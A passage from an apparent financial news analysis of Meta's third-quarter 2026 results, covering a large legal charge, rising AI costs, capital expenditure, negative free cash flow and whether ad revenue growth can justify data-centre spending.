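| | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 without the charge |
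|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $51.2 billion | $64.6 billion | $64.6 billion |
| Costs | $30.7 billion | $51.6 billion | $41.7 billion |
| Operating income | $20.5 billion | $13.0 billion | $22.9 billion |
| Operating margin | 40% | 20% | 35% |

The charge accounts for about 15 of the 20 percentage points. The other five reflect costs that grew 36% while revenue grew 26%.

AI accounts for a large part of those remaining costs, but not all of them. Li said costs rose in the second quarter mainly because of pay, infrastructure, legal matters and fees for using other companies' AI. Research and development cost $21.7 billion, 67% more than a year earlier, and much of the increase in pay went to AI specialists. The quarter's costs included $2.4 billion in legal charges and $1.2 billion in severance for about 8,000 job cuts.

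Meta may face more legal costs. On 21 October, hours before it published its results, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Meta plans to appeal.

Net income is an especially poor guide to the ad business this year. It rose from $2.7 billion to $9.9 billion, but the earlier quarter included a one-time tax charge of $15.93 billion. Without that charge, the earlier figure would have been $18.64 billion (Meta, 2025), and net income would have fallen by almost half.

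Meta's capital expenditure was $34.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. Most of this spending has not yet reduced profit, because Meta pays for servers upfront but records their cost gradually over their useful life. If the quarter's purchases last eight years on average, they will add about $4.4 billion a year to costs.

Spending on data centres reduces free cash flow immediately. Meta calculates free cash flow as the cash its operations generate minus what it spends on property and equipment, including payments on some leases. In the third quarter, it fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion. Cash from operations rose by nearly $3 billion, but capital expenditure rose by more than $15 billion. The lawsuits hurt profit that quarter, but the settlement probably had little effect on free cash flow, because Meta will pay the states over about a decade.

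Meta will probably use more cash in the fourth quarter than in the third. It expects capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026 and had spent about $86 billion by the end of September, which leaves $49 billion to $59 billion for the last three months. Cash from operations would have to rise by half from the third quarter to cover even the low end.

### Whether ads can pay for the data centres

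Meta's shares rose in after-hours trading following the results, by between 2.9% and about 5% depending on the report, then fell 5.4% in the next day's session.

Meta's large ad business is still growing quickly, which supports the optimists' case. Meta forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $73 billion to $76 billion. If ads keep their usual share of revenue, they will bring in about $250 billion for the year, more than the $240 billion forecast that The Brandberries reported in May. In July Zuckerberg said that Meta's ad revenue was growing faster in dollars than any other company's reported ad business, and he took this as proof that its AI investments were paying off. His comparison covers only growth, so it does not show that Meta has overtaken Google in total ad revenue.

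Before the results, Melissa Otto of S&P Global put analysts' average forecast for Meta's 2026 capital expenditure at about $140 billion, almost double the 2025 figure. She said investors still wanted to know how the spending would produce shareholder returns, according to Gerut. Meta has already changed how it funds itself. Its long-term debt rose from $58.7 billion to $83.7 billion in the first half of 2026, and it bought back no shares, after spending $22.9 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025. It also plans to create a new class of stock and move money from its virtual reality business to AI.

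Meta is using much of the new computing power for work other than ads. Zuckerberg said in July that a "substantial amount" goes towards training models so that Meta can be a leading AI lab. The rest supports Meta's existing apps and ads, new consumer products, business agents and AI services for other companies. Meta may also sell some of the capacity directly. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up a Muse personal agent in its first six weeks, but Meta has not disclosed how much revenue the agents bring in.

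The answer depends heavily on how much of the spending belongs to ads. Suppose the equipment lasts five years, and ignore electricity, staff and interest. With ad revenue of $250 billion a year, each extra 1% is worth $2.5 billion:

| Share of $140 billion that serves ads | Cost per year over five years | Lasting rise in ad revenue needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | $5.6 billion | 2.2% |
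| Half | $14 billion | 5.6% |
| All | $28 billion | 11.2% |

A lasting gain of 2.2% seems achievable given the conversion improvements Meta has reported for its ranking models, although revenue does not necessarily rise as much as conversions. A gain of 11.2% from one year's spending is much less plausible, and spending another $140 billion in 2027 would require a further gain of the same size. Counting all the ad growth as a return on AI overstates that return, since some of the growth would have happened anyway. But much of the spending is a bet on other products, so charging all of it to ads understates the return.

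Meta's accounts cannot settle the dispute because they do not show what the ad systems cost to run. They divide the company only into its apps and its virtual and augmented reality business.

Li said that Meta is laying the foundations for data centres now and can decide later how many servers to put in them, which would let it adjust its spending from 2028 if demand is lower than expected. For 2026 and 2027, Meta plans to build as much capacity as possible.
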